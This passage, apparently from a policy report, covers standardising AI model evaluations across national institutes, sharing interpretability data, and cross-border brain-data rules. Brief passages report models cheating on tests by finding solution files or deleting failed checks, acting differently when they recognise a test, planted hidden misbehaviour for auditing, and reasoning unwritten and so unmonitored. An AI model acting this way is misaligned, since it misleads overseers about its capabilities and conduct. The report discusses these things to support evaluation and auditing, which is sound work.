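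To choose a test, the evaluator surveys public test sets, reads some of the questions and checks their difficulty. If every leading model scores 95%, the test can no longer separate them. The evaluator also considers the number of questions, the cost and the risk of contamination. Any choice to use automatic grading should be justified at this stage, because evaluators may be tempted to measure whatever a machine can easily score.

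Governments should use a fixed protocol that specifies the questions, the wording of the prompts, how the evaluator runs the model and the scoring rules. The protocol should resemble real use as closely as is practical, and it must fit the budget.

**Elicit.** The evaluator tries different prompts and settings. Tuning a prompt on the same questions used for the final score will overstate the result. NAAIMES calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes, and recommends dividing the questions into three separate groups: two to five questions for first experiments, 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% for the final score.

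With 200 questions, the final score would be based on only 40 to 60 of them. At a score of 70%, the standard error, a measure of sampling uncertainty, would be six to seven percentage points, so following the advice closely requires a large test set. NAAIMES treats the percentages as a rule of thumb and notes that the tuning share can be smaller when there are many questions.

The evaluator starts the run with a few questions to catch faults before paying for the full test. The logs should include everything the model received and produced, along with the settings and the versions of the model and code. The evaluator also records which company hosted the model, since the same model can perform differently on different services.

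During debugging, the evaluator reads transcripts, especially of failures, and looks for cheating, such as a model finding a solution file or deleting a check that its code failed. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Comparing early results with published scores can reveal that a hosting service is running a weakened version of the model. If another model grades the answers, people should check a sample of its grades. The final report should include a measure of uncertainty.

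### What has to be the same

According to the document, evaluators should always score outputs with the same criteria and the same graders, because otherwise a difference in scores may reflect the grading rather than the answers. Whether they should also generate the outputs with identical prompts and settings depends on what they want to know.

How to interpret the pilot's SQuAD2.0 results depends on what the test is meant to measure. If it is meant to measure how the model responds to plain instructions, all three institutes should use the same ones, and the American result should be left out of the comparison. If it is meant to measure how well the model can perform, the American figure is the most informative of the three and the British one is probably an underestimate, because a fixed prompt may suit one model and hold back another.

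Because of this flexibility, a score partly reflects how hard an institute searched for the model's best performance. NAAIMES sets no standard amount of effort, but it asks evaluators to record every setting they tried and why they kept or rejected it, so a reader can at least see how much work went into a result.

The document does not explain how to build new tests or interpret results. It also leaves out several kinds of evaluation:

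- tests of agents, although much of the advice applies to them
- tests of safeguards, in which evaluators try to get round a model's protections
- propensity tests, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way
- human uplift studies, which measure how much better people do a task with AI than with, say, an internet search
- assessments by specialists of whether a system can do professional work

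Most of the Network's joint work since the pilot falls into these gaps, because the February 2025 exercise tested safeguards and the July 2025 exercise tested agents. NAAIMES chose automatic tests, which are among the easiest to standardise, because new evaluators will probably run them first. The institutes therefore have joint guidance for tests like those in the pilot, but not yet for some of the tests most relevant to misuse.

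### Shared tools and an American draft

The UK institute's Inspect and Singapore's open-source toolkit Moonshot are software frameworks for running evaluations. The evaluator selects a model and a test set, and the framework sends the questions, handles errors and logs the results. Both include many public test sets. Their parts are interchangeable, so an evaluator can test another model without rewriting the whole evaluation. Institutes that use the same framework can also read each other's logs, as members did in the February 2025 cybersecurity tests.

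In this respect the frameworks resemble BIDS, which lets one program read scans from many laboratories. They also share its limitation. Inspect users still choose the temperature, prompt, text limit and grading rule, so two institutes could both use Inspect and still get results as far apart as the SQuAD2.0 scores.

The written guidance draws heavily on NIST AI 800-2, an American guide to automated tests of language models. In February 2026 NIST said it had recently released the guide as a draft for comment, and the Network's July document still cites the initial public draft. The Network borrows the guide's principles for designing a protocol and refers readers to it for detail at most steps. The Network's document adds more specific advice for outside evaluators, particularly on elicitation. NIST also wrote that the consensus that members published in February reflected much of its institute's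 existing work. An institute with enough staff to write a detailed draft early can evidently shape what the others adopt.

Members have not agreed on a common form for reporting results. When they met in San Diego in December 2025, they supported reports that others can use to repeat a test but did not agree on how flexible a template should be, according to UK AISI. BIDS solved a similar problem with a short list of required items and a program that checks for them. A comparable list for AI evaluations might begin with the model version, the hosting service, the prompt, the text limit and the grading rule, since each can change a score.

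### When two institutes report different scores

Suppose two institutes test one model's knowledge of network security. Each draws 200 different questions at random from a large common pool and asks each question once. One institute reports 70% and the other 60%. Some of the gap could be luck, because one institute may have drawn easier questions. For a score *p* on *n* questions, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*):

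```
First institute:   √(0.70 × 0.30 / 200) = 0.032, or 3.2 points
Second institute:  √(0.60 × 0.40 / 200) = 0.035, or 3.5 points
Difference:        √(0.032² + 0.035²)   = 0.047, or 4.7 points
```

The 10-point gap is about 2.1 times the standard error of the difference. If the institutes had tested in the same way, chance would produce a gap at least this large in about one comparison in 28. Sampling error alone is therefore a possible but poor explanation, and the institutes should examine their settings. With only 50 questions each, the standard error would be 9.5 points and the same gap would be unremarkable.

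The quickest check is for each institute to grade the other's saved answers. If the scores then agree, the grading caused the gap in scores. If they don't, the institutes can run both sets of questions with one institute's prompts and settings, and then with the other's. If a gap remains under identical settings, the questions or the hosting service probably caused it. These checks require both institutes to have kept full logs.

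The history of BIDS suggests that shared software will spread sooner than comparable results, unless institutes also agree on protocols and quality checks. Like a laboratory that converts its files to BIDS, an institute can adopt Inspect and keep its own prompts, graders and habits. To produce comparable results, it must give up some of those choices, even when its government has asked a slightly different question. This prediction is an inference from brain research and the three exercises, not one the institutes have made. It would be wrong if institutes that shared only software regularly reported scores for the same model that differed by no more than sampling error.

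Outside pressure could shorten the delay. Funders' rules helped BIDS and NWB spread, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible, as NAAIMES notes. AI testers also have an advantage over brain scientists because they can copy most settings exactly. The International Brain Laboratory could give every site the same equipment but could not make every experimenter handle a mouse the same way. In the pilot, by contrast, staff closed most of the GSM8K gap within weeks by exchanging code and logs.

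Human judgement is hard to standardise. Australian and Japanese graders used the same guide and apparently graded the same 25 transcripts, but one group counted more than twice as many passes as the other. Institutes could practise on a shared set of difficult cases and compare their verdicts before grading the rest. Seah and colleagues similarly recommend agreeing on ambiguous tasks before the evaluation starts.

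## Shared datasets for interpretability research

A joint test shows what a model wrote, but an institute that wants to know why needs data from inside the model. Researchers could share four kinds of material: raw activations, dictionaries of features learned from them, labels for those features, and models deliberately given a hidden property.

### Activations, features and labels

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in a series of layers. At each layer, Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, holds 2,304 numbers, called activations, for every token. These are hard to interpret directly. Many researchers have believed that models mix unrelated concepts in the same numbers, so they train a second network to separate the concepts.

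The most common network of this kind is a sparse autoencoder. It learns a long list of patterns, called features, and describes each set of activations as a combination of just a few of them. The list is its dictionary. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the basic version:

```
h    = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)
x̂    = W_D h + b_D
loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁
```

Here *x* is the set of activations and *h* gives the strength of each feature. ReLU turns negative values into zero, so most features are off at any moment and typically 20 to 200 are on. The second line rebuilds the activations from those few features. Training adjusts *W* and *b* to make the loss small. The first term of the loss penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises heavy use of features. The researcher chooses λ, which sets the balance between the two terms, so two laboratories can get different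 dictionaries from identical activations.

People can use a feature only after someone has worked out what it responds to. Neuronpedia, a public platform for interpretability data, holds a feature from the small model Pythia-70M that a language model labelled "instances of the word 'Download'". People can write labels too, but feature dictionaries often have tens of thousands of entries. To check a label, Karvonen and colleagues have a language model use it to predict which other texts will activate the feature. Labels can still mislead. A feature for words beginning with S might respond to 95% of them and miss the rest, seemingly at random, because more specific features respond to those words instead.

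Nobody knows the correct features of an ordinary model, so researchers can't check a method's results against them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) warns that several popular methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which a standard brain-imaging analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. A shared dataset could guard against such false findings by including features from a copy of the model with random weights, so that users can compare them with the features from the trained model.

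Models with a known hidden property give researchers something closer to an answer key. Researchers train a model to misbehave in a particular way, then ask auditors who don't know what the behaviour is to find it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool that translates activations into ordinary sentences. On an intentionally misaligned model, AI auditors with the tool outperformed the alternatives and could succeed without seeing the model's training data. One weakness of such tests is that a planted behaviour may be easier to find than one that arose in ordinary training.

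### Raw data, derived data and provenance

Neuroscientists distinguish raw measurements, such as voltages, from derived data, such as the times at which neurons fired. Provenance is the record of how the derived data were produced from the raw data, including the software, its version and its settings. BIDS requires anyone who shares a processed dataset to name the software that produced it.

Activations resemble raw measurements in that researchers derive features and labels from them. However, a second laboratory can recompute activations, apart from small rounding differences, so a complete record of how they were produced can replace the stored file.

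*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026), which trains sparse autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B, gives a good idea of what such a record contains.

| Item | Why a later user needs it | Entry in the Gemma paper |
|---|---|---|
| Exact weights | Further training or compression changes the activations | Gemma-2-2B |
| Layer, and the point within it | Each point holds different numbers | layer 12, after the layer has added its output |
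| Tokeniser and its settings | A different split of the text gives different numbers | documents split separately, start marker added, cut at 1,024 tokens |
| Input texts | The texts determine which features a dictionary can learn | Pile Uncopyrighted, with separate documents for training and validation |
| Processing code | Versions differ and contain errors | TransformerLens 2.16.1, PyTorch 2.7.1, 16-bit numbers |

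Shared interpretability datasets are documented unevenly. Neuronpedia's record for the "Download" feature lists the layer, text collections, number format and labelling model, but not the weight revision or tokeniser version. Another Neuronpedia feature, from a dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B, is labelled "phrases related to data export and file formats". Its page title identifies the model and layer, but the settings section shows the message "No Configuration Found".

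Shared datasets also need to specify exactly which dictionary each feature comes from. *SAEVerbalizer Data*, which reuses Neuronpedia's labels, identifies features by their number in a single Google dictionary for layer 16. In any other dictionary, the same number refers to an unrelated feature. Choosing a dictionary can also be awkward. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used the recommended sparse autoencoders from one of Google's releases. It also used transcoders, a related tool that predicts the output of one part of a layer from its input. Google had not recommended particular transcoders, so the researchers chose a file for each layer by hand and published the file names.

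A reusable record should state the licences as well. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) lists separate terms for the models, dictionaries and texts it draws on, and it uses one set of transcoders with their creator's personal permission. A laboratory that wants to pass such material on has to check each of these terms.

### When recomputing is cheaper than storing

Suppose a laboratory runs a billion tokens through a model with 8 billion weights and 32 layers. The model holds 4,096 numbers per token at each layer, and each number takes up 2 bytes.

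```
One layer:   1,000,000,000 × 4,096 × 2 bytes = 8.2 terabytes
32 layers:   8.192 terabytes × 32            = 262 terabytes
```

Processing a token takes roughly two operations per weight, or 1.6 × 10¹⁹ operations for the whole collection. A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would need about 11 hours. At illustrative round prices of $3 an hour for the chip and $20 per terabyte per month for storage, one run costs about $33. Storing a single layer costs $164 a month, and storing all 32 costs about $5,240. Downloading one layer at a gigabit per second takes 18 hours, longer than recomputing it.

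At these prices, storing one layer saves money only if people use it more than about five times a month. The threshold is lower for larger models, because the cost of a run grows with the number of weights, while the size of a stored layer grows only with the numbers per token. For a model with 70 billion weights and 8,192 numbers per token, a run costs about $292 and storing a layer costs about $328 a month, so storage breaks even at about one use a month.

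Storing activations also makes sense when users have no suitable chips, when the developer may withdraw the model, or when many people need the same small sample. For example, three of the eight measures in SAEBench require only a dictionary and saved activations, so researchers can compute them for a new dictionary without running the language model again.

Producing dictionaries can require a lot of temporary storage. Google DeepMind (2025) stored about 110 petabytes of data, about 420 times as much as in the 32-layer example, to make Gemma Scope 2, its collection of interpretability tools for the Gemma 3 models. The finished tools have just over a trillion parameters, which would take up about 4 terabytes at 4 bytes each. Sharing the finished dictionaries with a good provenance record is therefore far more practical than sharing the activations used to produce them.

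### The main public resources

Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, created Neuronpedia. He opened its code to the public in March 2025, along with 4 terabytes of datasets, according to *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025). Neuronpedia now offers more than 5 terabytes of data and a search across 50 million features and similar items. The whole collection is smaller than the single stored layer in the calculation above, so it must consist mostly of derived data and selected examples. Neuronpedia's *Introduction* also lists 8.6 million individual neurons in ten models. Full downloads exist for only some sparse autoencoders, but the staff can usually prepare others within 48 hours of a request, according to Neuronpedia's *API and Exports*.

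The first Gemma Scope covered Gemma 2. Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025, covers every size of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* explains that each dictionary for a base model has a matching version for the chat model, because the extra training that turns a base model into a chat model changes its activations. Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* that Neuronpedia was still finishing labels and display pages for some of the models in late January 2026.

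For SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 dictionaries, using seven designs, and scored them on eight measures. Most earlier work had judged a dictionary by how accurately it rebuilt the activations with a given number of features, but improvements on that measure did not reliably carry over to practical tasks. One design, Matryoshka, did slightly worse on that measure but much better at separating concepts from one another. If the field had adopted the usual measure as its official standard, it would have favoured the wrong designs for separating concepts.

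The National Deep Inference Fabric, an American academic project, shares computing instead of files. It runs large open models on its own machines, and researchers send it experiments that read or change the models' activations. Chanin and colleagues announced a collaboration between the project and Neuronpedia in January 2026. For large collections of activations, this approach saves storage because only the instructions and results have to be sent.

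All these resources depend on open weights. Neuronpedia lists models from Google, Alibaba, Meta and DeepSeek, but its only OpenAI models are open ones such as GPT-2 Small and gpt-oss-20b. The strongest models are missing because companies keep their weights private for commercial and security reasons. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic used their translation tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and found cases in which the model represented its situation as a test but its output did not mention this. But the trained versions of the tool they gave to other researchers are for open models only.

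A company could publish activations from a private model without its weights. Outsiders could look for patterns, but they could not change an activation and see whether the model's behaviour changed, so they would struggle to show that a pattern caused anything.

### Standardise now or wait?

Some of the groundwork for a standard already exists. In August 2026, Neuronpedia released interp-engine, software that gives the same names to 34 measuring points across many model designs. Lin (2026) reports in *Introducing: interp-engine* that his team compared its outputs with those of other programs on more than 50 models, and found and helped fix several errors in the other programs. Anyone who had saved activations from a faulty version would now need to replace them, but they can tell whether a dataset is affected only if it records the software version. Until there is a standard, researchers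 will keep creating datasets with gaps like this, and the missing details will become harder to recover.

The argument for waiting is that researchers may soon abandon whatever they standardise. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into components and describing how these interact. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text has gone better. The need for interpretability has also become more urgent, because developers watch for misbehaviour partly by reading a model's written reasoning, and newer models can solve harder problems without writing their reasoning down.

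*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar move by Google DeepMind's team from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems. The team released Gemma Scope 2 even though it had given fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Teams with these aims would probably find well-documented examples of misbehaviour, including the model's activations at the time, more useful than a complete catalogue of features.

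Some researchers now doubt that dictionaries are necessary. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that a network's own neurons are already readable. He reports that in preliminary checks of the open model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of the neuron directions his team examined had one main job. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. He calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job.

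Evidence from practical tests is more mixed. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons did help an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that the researchers had altered.

These arguments for waiting apply far more to features than to provenance. Sparse autoencoders, transcoders, text translations and single neurons all start from particular weights, texts, measuring points and code. If Cammarata is right, provenance becomes even more useful, because a neuron's number identifies the same neuron for everyone who has the same weights, without a separate dictionary. BIDS similarly set rules for raw scans several years before it set common principles for processed data.

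Judging from BIDS and from how quickly interpretability methods have changed, a standard for provenance will probably outlast a standard for any one kind of feature. This prediction would be wrong if, in five years, researchers still exchanged sparse autoencoders in today's format but had been forced to replace the basic provenance fields.

Some new models carry several parallel streams of activations through their layers, so a layer number alone no longer identifies where a measurement came from. Feature formats, however, can stay the same when the method changes. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of the Jacobian lens, a tool that reads out the concepts a model represents at its middle layers. They changed how they calculate the lens but kept its form, a single table of numbers for each layer, so the new version can replace the old one directly.

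## National and community control over brain data

A standard format does not determine who controls a brain scan. Scientists and officials use the term "data sovereignty" for four different claims, and a measure that satisfies one may not help with the others.

### Four claims under one name

Suppose a hospital in Nairobi scans a Kenyan woman's brain for a study funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). An American archive stores the scan, and a laboratory in Germany analyses it.

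The woman, not the Kenyan state, holds data protection rights over her scan, such as the right to know who has it. These rights change as the scan moves between countries. Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 allows the processing of her health data abroad only with her consent and appropriate safeguards. Once the scan reaches Germany, she also has rights under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which covers personal data that institutions in the EU process, wherever the person lives.

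The American archive may not regard the scan as personal data, even if the German laboratory does. *Which infrastructure can I use to share human neuroimaging data?* (Lefort-Besnard, Pron and Clement, 2025) explains that the American definition of anonymity focuses on identifying features such as a name, birth date or face. Under the European definition, data that single out one person are not anonymous, even without a name. Protection also ends at different times. Eke and colleagues point out that HIPAA, the American law on patient records, protects privacy for 50 years after a death, whereas GDPR rights end when the person dies.

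A government may also treat data about its population as a security asset that a hostile state could exploit. Its main concern is who else could obtain the scan, and the woman's wishes may not settle that. Kenya's act lets a minister protect the state's strategic interests by requiring some kinds of processing to take place on servers in the country. The United States could also restrict the scan. In December 2025, NIH published a draft policy that covers human data from all the research it supports, with no exception for foreign participants (NIH, 2025). If NIH adopted it, the archive would normally have to refuse to share the scan with a laboratory in Beijing, even if Kenya did not object.

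Kenya may also claim a share of what others gain from its population's data, such as training for its radiologists, a role for its scientists in the analysis, or affordable access to a diagnostic tool developed using the scans. A state with this aim may want scans to leave the country, but on better terms. Eke and colleagues link benefit sharing to the Nagoya Protocol, a treaty on genetic resources. However, the treaty's members excluded human genetic material, so Kenya would have to secure its share through contracts or its own laws.

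If the woman belongs to an Indigenous community, such as the Ogiek, the community may claim authority over what researchers ask about its members and how they describe the group. She can consent only for herself, and the Kenyan government may not represent the community's interests. Kenya's data protection act gives rights to individuals, so the community would probably need a separate agreement with the researchers.

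These claims can conflict. A rule that kept the scan in Nairobi would serve Kenya's security claim but would do nothing for a community that distrusts the state hospital. The woman might want as many scientists as possible to study her disease, and either the government or the community could block this.

### Indigenous data sovereignty

Many researchers now pair the FAIR goals with the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics). FAIR describes the condition of a dataset, while CARE concerns the people it came from and the purposes it serves. An archive could meet every FAIR goal and still ignore CARE, for example if its access committee had no member from the community and approved a study linking that community to alcohol dependence.

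In its draft, NIH recognises part of the problem by asking institutions that hold data outside the compulsory categories to consider whether the information could cause group harm or support discrimination, and whether a group's unusual attributes make its members easier to identify. But the institutions make this assessment themselves, and the draft's criteria don't give the community a vote.

In *The IBI Crosscultural Working Group to bring together global experts*, the International Brain Initiative announced a workshop on how to put Indigenous authority into practice in brain research, to be held at the University of British Columbia in September 2026 with scientists from 15 countries. The organisers noted that laws on neuroethics and Indigenous rights already exist, but said there was little evidence on how to implement them. They hoped to produce practical guidelines. Useful guidelines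 would have to settle who speaks for a community, and what happens to analyses already under way if the community withdraws its agreement.

### European transfer rules after Schrems II

The GDPR restricts transfers of personal data to countries outside the EU. Suppose the German laboratory has measured the woman's hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, and wants to send the figure back to the American archive with her participant code. Its lawyers would have to consider:

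- whether the figure and code are personal data, since the transfer rules apply only if they are
- whether an adequacy decision covers the archive, meaning that the European Commission has found the protection there good enough
- whether the archive can sign a contract that promises European standards of protection, or offer a similar safeguard
- whether a narrow exception applies, such as the woman's explicit consent or an important public interest

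Until 2020 many transfers to the United States relied on the Privacy Shield, an adequacy decision for American organisations that publicly committed to a set of privacy rules. The Court of Justice of the EU struck it down on 16 July 2020 in Schrems II, a case about Facebook. The court found that American intelligence agencies could collect more of Europeans' data than was strictly necessary, and that Europeans had no effective way to challenge this. Standard contracts remained valid, but senders now had to check whether the law in the recipient's country would allow the recipient to comply with the contract.

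In July 2023 the Commission adopted a replacement, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, after the US government set new limits on surveillance and created a court to hear complaints. In September 2025 the EU's General Court rejected a challenge to the framework by the French politician Philippe Latombe, who appealed. The framework covers only organisations that join it, and only those under the authority of the US Federal Trade Commission or Department of Transportation can join. This excludes NIH and, in general, public and non-profit universities. They still depend on contracts and exceptions, although the new limits on surveillance make a contract easier to justify.

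In a separate case in September 2025, the Court of Justice ruled that coded data are not always personal data for a recipient who has no realistic means of identifying anyone. The sender, who holds the key to the codes, must still treat them as personal. The ruling may make it easier to share a table of hippocampal volumes, but it is harder to apply to a whole scan because researchers disagree about how easily a scan can identify someone.

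Legal uncertainty affects where European scientists put their data. Lefort-Besnard and colleagues identified 78 services for sharing data and judged only nine suitable for EU researchers who want to share raw brain scans of living people. They rejected more than two dozen because the servers were outside the EU. This rule is stricter than the GDPR, which allows transfers with a legal basis, so nine is a cautious count. But some of the nine, such as DataverseNL in the Netherlands, accept uploads only from members of certain institutions. Of 81 people who answered the group's survey, 33 knew of a suitable service and 18 had used one.

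Data sent to the United States also have to satisfy American rules. A researcher from another country submitted de-identified patient data to a spinal cord injury archive at the University of California. The archive accepts only HIPAA-compliant data, and its curators were unsure whether the submission complied. Eke and colleagues use the case to show that the depositor has to learn another country's definition of de-identification.

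### What the transfer rules have cost

In 2019 Finland's National Institute for Health and Welfare stopped sharing data with the laboratory of Francis Collins, then director of NIH, because of concerns about the GDPR. This disrupted a study of type 2 diabetes that had used 32,000 DNA samples and built on decades of joint work.

The halt came a year before Schrems II, while the Privacy Shield was still valid. NIH could not join the Privacy Shield because the regulators that enforced it had no authority over NIH. American federal agencies also generally cannot sign the standard contracts, because doing so would put them under the authority of European courts. The main obstacle was therefore the recipient's legal position, which better encryption or a better consent form would not have changed.

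The International Genomics of Alzheimer's Project also restricted sharing with partners outside the EU, citing the GDPR. Its members now run separate analyses, which Eke and colleagues describe as slower, more expensive and less valuable scientifically. Three groups of European academies estimated in 2021 that the GDPR had affected about 5,000 joint projects with NIH in 2019. An "affected" project could have stopped or just needed extra paperwork, so the figure doesn't show how much research the rule prevented.

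The Finnish and Alzheimer's cases both come from genomics, and the estimate of 5,000 covers medical research in general. The evidence on brain scans mostly concerns the difficulty of finding a lawful archive. Similar halts in imaging are reasonable to expect, since the same law applies and federal laboratories have the same trouble with contracts. But genetic studies have relied on very large international collections for longer, so there may have been more genetic research to disrupt.

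### American rules on sensitive data

Unlike the European rules, which protect individuals, the US Justice Department's rule on bulk data protects national security. It took effect on 8 April 2025. According to the summary in Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of policy changes, the rule bars Americans from knowingly taking part in data brokerage with a "country of concern" or people linked to one. Data brokerage includes selling data, licensing access to them and similar commercial deals. The countries are China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela.

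The rule applies to data on more than a set number of Americans, such as 100 for genomic data or 10,000 for health data. It covers de-identified data too, because the government is worried about what a hostile state could learn from the whole collection. The rule exempts work under federal grants, which leaves agencies such as NIH to set their own restrictions. NIH had already barred institutions in the six countries from its controlled-access archives, which release data only to approved applicants under stated conditions.

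Universities have been slow to respond. The University of California, Los Angeles, announced its review process in October 2026, eighteen months after the Justice Department's rule took effect, according to the Daily Bruin's *UCLA to limit data sharing with 'countries of concern'* (2026). More than a dozen other universities have also complied. UCLA's process covers biological samples as well as data, and the university encouraged staff to set up contracts before transferring research materials.

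#### The NIH draft policy

NIH's December 2025 draft would go further for brain research. It lists 11 types of data that must have access controls, including genomic data, personal health data and images of the face or head. The first part of the list largely follows the Justice Department's categories. NIH itself added head imaging, and the draft sets no minimum number of participants for it.

An archive that holds such data would have to review each request in advance, verify the applicant's identity, restrict sharing with the six countries, and meet a security standard such as NIST SP 800-171. Asking users to register would not be enough. A laboratory could still share head scans openly if participants had explicitly consented to open sharing and its institution had judged the risk very low. It could also do so where federal law or an international agreement provided for open sharing.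 Laboratories would not have to restrict access to data they had shared before the policy took effect.

This would change how OpenNeuro normally works. Most open archives now let anyone who accepts the terms of use download a dataset. A new NIH-funded dataset could go into such an archive only if it met the conditions for open sharing. Otherwise it would need a controlled archive. NIH already closes its own controlled archives to institutions in China and the other five countries, so researchers there would lose access to types of data they can download today.

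NIH says it wrote the draft to replace overlapping requirements with one consistent set, and because it has to respond to the Justice Department's rule and the presidential order behind it. It also cites a 2023 law that required it to consider national security in its genomic policies. Finally, it cites a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, recommending that NIH monitor how researchers protect human genomic data. The law and the report are both about genomics, so they give little direct support for the rule on head scans.

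Leaders of the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study, which follows nearly 12,000 young Americans, objected to the breadth and cost of the NIH's draft policy on access to human data. The Transmitter's *Neuroscientists challenge NIH’s proposed human-data access policy* (2026) reports that they expected it to cover almost all NIH-funded research on people, including data with no meaningful risk of identifying anyone. They estimated that meeting the security standard could cost an institution hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars. They proposed tiers instead, with different requirements for identified, identifiable and properly de-identified data.

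Anita Jwa, who was drafting OpenNeuro's response, called controls on all human brain imaging somewhat disproportionate. She accepted that some datasets need them, such as those with sensitive questionnaires or signs of a rare disease, and asked NIH for guidance on judging sensitivity.

The ABCD Study's complaint is compatible with restricting access, since the study already limits its data to approved researchers. Susan Tapert, one of its investigators, wrote in a personal comment that she fully supported protecting participants but objected to the security standard, which the government designed for sensitive official information that could affect national security. Her comment is one of 142 in NIH's *Compiled Public Comments on the Request for Information* (2026). In another, Lucina Uddin, a brain-imaging researcher at UCLA, warned that scientists with fewer resources cannot readily meet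 the standard. In the Kenyan example, the hospital in Nairobi might struggle to qualify for access to the American archive's copies of its own patients' scans.

FABBS (2026), a federation of behavioural and brain science societies, pointed out that the protected health data include height and weight. AMIA (2026), the American association for medical informatics, was more supportive of NIH's effort to modernise its policies. It still asked for a flexible, risk-based framework instead of rigid lists of data types, and for rules that allow responsible international collaboration.

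The objectors would bear much of the burden, and they have an interest in emphasising it. NIH justifies the draft by citing security directives and does not describe any case of a foreign government misusing shared brain scans. The absence of a known case is weak reassurance, because governments may not disclose such incidents and nobody can withdraw a dataset after thousands of people have copied it. Still, a tiered system would meet most of the objections and let NIH restrict the most sensitive collections.

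NIH has not finalized the policy. Comments closed on 18 March 2026, and Harvard Medical School, in a list with entries up to mid-November, still described the proposals as under consideration.

### China's rules on exporting human data

China regulates brain scans and genetic data differently. Brain scans fall under the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021, which treats health data as sensitive. An institution that wants to send such data abroad usually needs a government security assessment, a standard contract filed with the regulator, or an official certificate. Under rules from March 2024, the security assessment is compulsory if an institution exports sensitive data on 10,000 or more people in a year. It is also compulsory for any amount of data the government classes as "important data".

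China has had separate regulations for genetic material and data since 2019. Foreign organisations may not collect or store Chinese genetic material in the country, or send it abroad, so they have to work with a Chinese partner. The partner must notify the authorities and supply a backup copy before giving genetic data to a foreign organisation. Some collections, such as genome sequences from more than 500 people, also need a security review.

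Detailed rules from 2023 exclude clinical, imaging and protein data from China's controls on genetic data. If a hospital in Shanghai scans a volunteer and sequences her DNA, the scan comes under the privacy law, while the sequence must satisfy both that law and the genetic controls. NIH's draft would put both kinds of data on the same list. The British government has also singled out genetics, and the Department of Health and Social Care's *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026) sets expectations for how approved users obtain genomic data.

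### Data as a national asset

*Global brain research in the era of national data sovereignty* (2026), which *Nature Neuroscience* accepted in May, argues that artificial intelligence has made data more valuable and that governments increasingly treat data as national assets under legal, economic and geopolitical control. Brain imaging of whole populations adds to the strategic value of brain data, just when neuroscientists need large and varied international datasets. The paper warns that this conflict could leave some populations out of research, slow innovation and deepen inequalities in brain health, and it calls for an international coordinating body.

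This diagnosis of "sovereignty" fits the American and Chinese security rules well. It fits the Finnish halt less well, because the GDPR gives rights to individuals and does not treat their data as the property of a state. The remedies also differ. A contract that NIH could lawfully sign would probably have allowed the diabetes study to continue, but a university in Beijing cannot escape an American ban by improving its privacy protection. Treating both as problems of sovereignty could therefore lead negotiators to spend years on common privacy rules when the obstacle is distrust between governments.

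Researchers also need practical help with existing rules. BRIDGE, an international project on sharing brain and mental health data, held a workshop in Johannesburg in December 2025 with funding from the Wellcome Trust, a British charity. More than 50 people attended, including ethicists, lawyers and people with experience of mental illness. One aim was to support a handbook on sharing data within and across borders.

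### Federated analysis

In federated analysis, each site keeps its data and shares only results or model updates. The best-known example in brain research is ENIGMA, a consortium formed in 2009 to combine brain scans with genetic data. By 2020 it had more than 1,400 scientists in 43 countries.

In a typical ENIGMA study, a working group chooses a question and writes a protocol. Each site analyses its own scans using the same software, quality checks and statistical script, then sends its results to the coordinators, who combine them. In 2016, ENIGMA's schizophrenia group used this method to compare 2,028 patients with 2,540 healthy people from 15 centres. The patients' hippocampi were smaller by 0.46 standard deviations on average. Some ENIGMA groups also pool individual records where their agreements allow it.

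Suppose three sites measure how much smaller a brain region is in patients, in standard deviations. They report effects of 0.20, 0.30 and 0.10, with standard errors of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.10. The coordinator gives each result a weight of one divided by its squared standard error, so that precise results count for more:

```
Site   Effect   Standard error   Weight   Weight × effect
A       0.20         0.10          100         20.0
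B       0.30         0.20           25          7.5
C       0.10         0.10          100         10.0
Total                              225         37.5

Pooled effect:           37.5 / 225 = 0.167
Pooled standard error:   1 / √225   = 0.067
```

A simple average would be 0.20. The pooled effect is lower because site B, which reported the largest effect, was the least precise, so its result counts only a quarter as much as each of the others. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.04 to 0.30. Site A's effect is twice its standard error, and the effects at B and C are less than twice theirs, but the pooled effect is 2.5 times its standard error. The pooled result is therefore stronger evidence of an effect than any single site's result.

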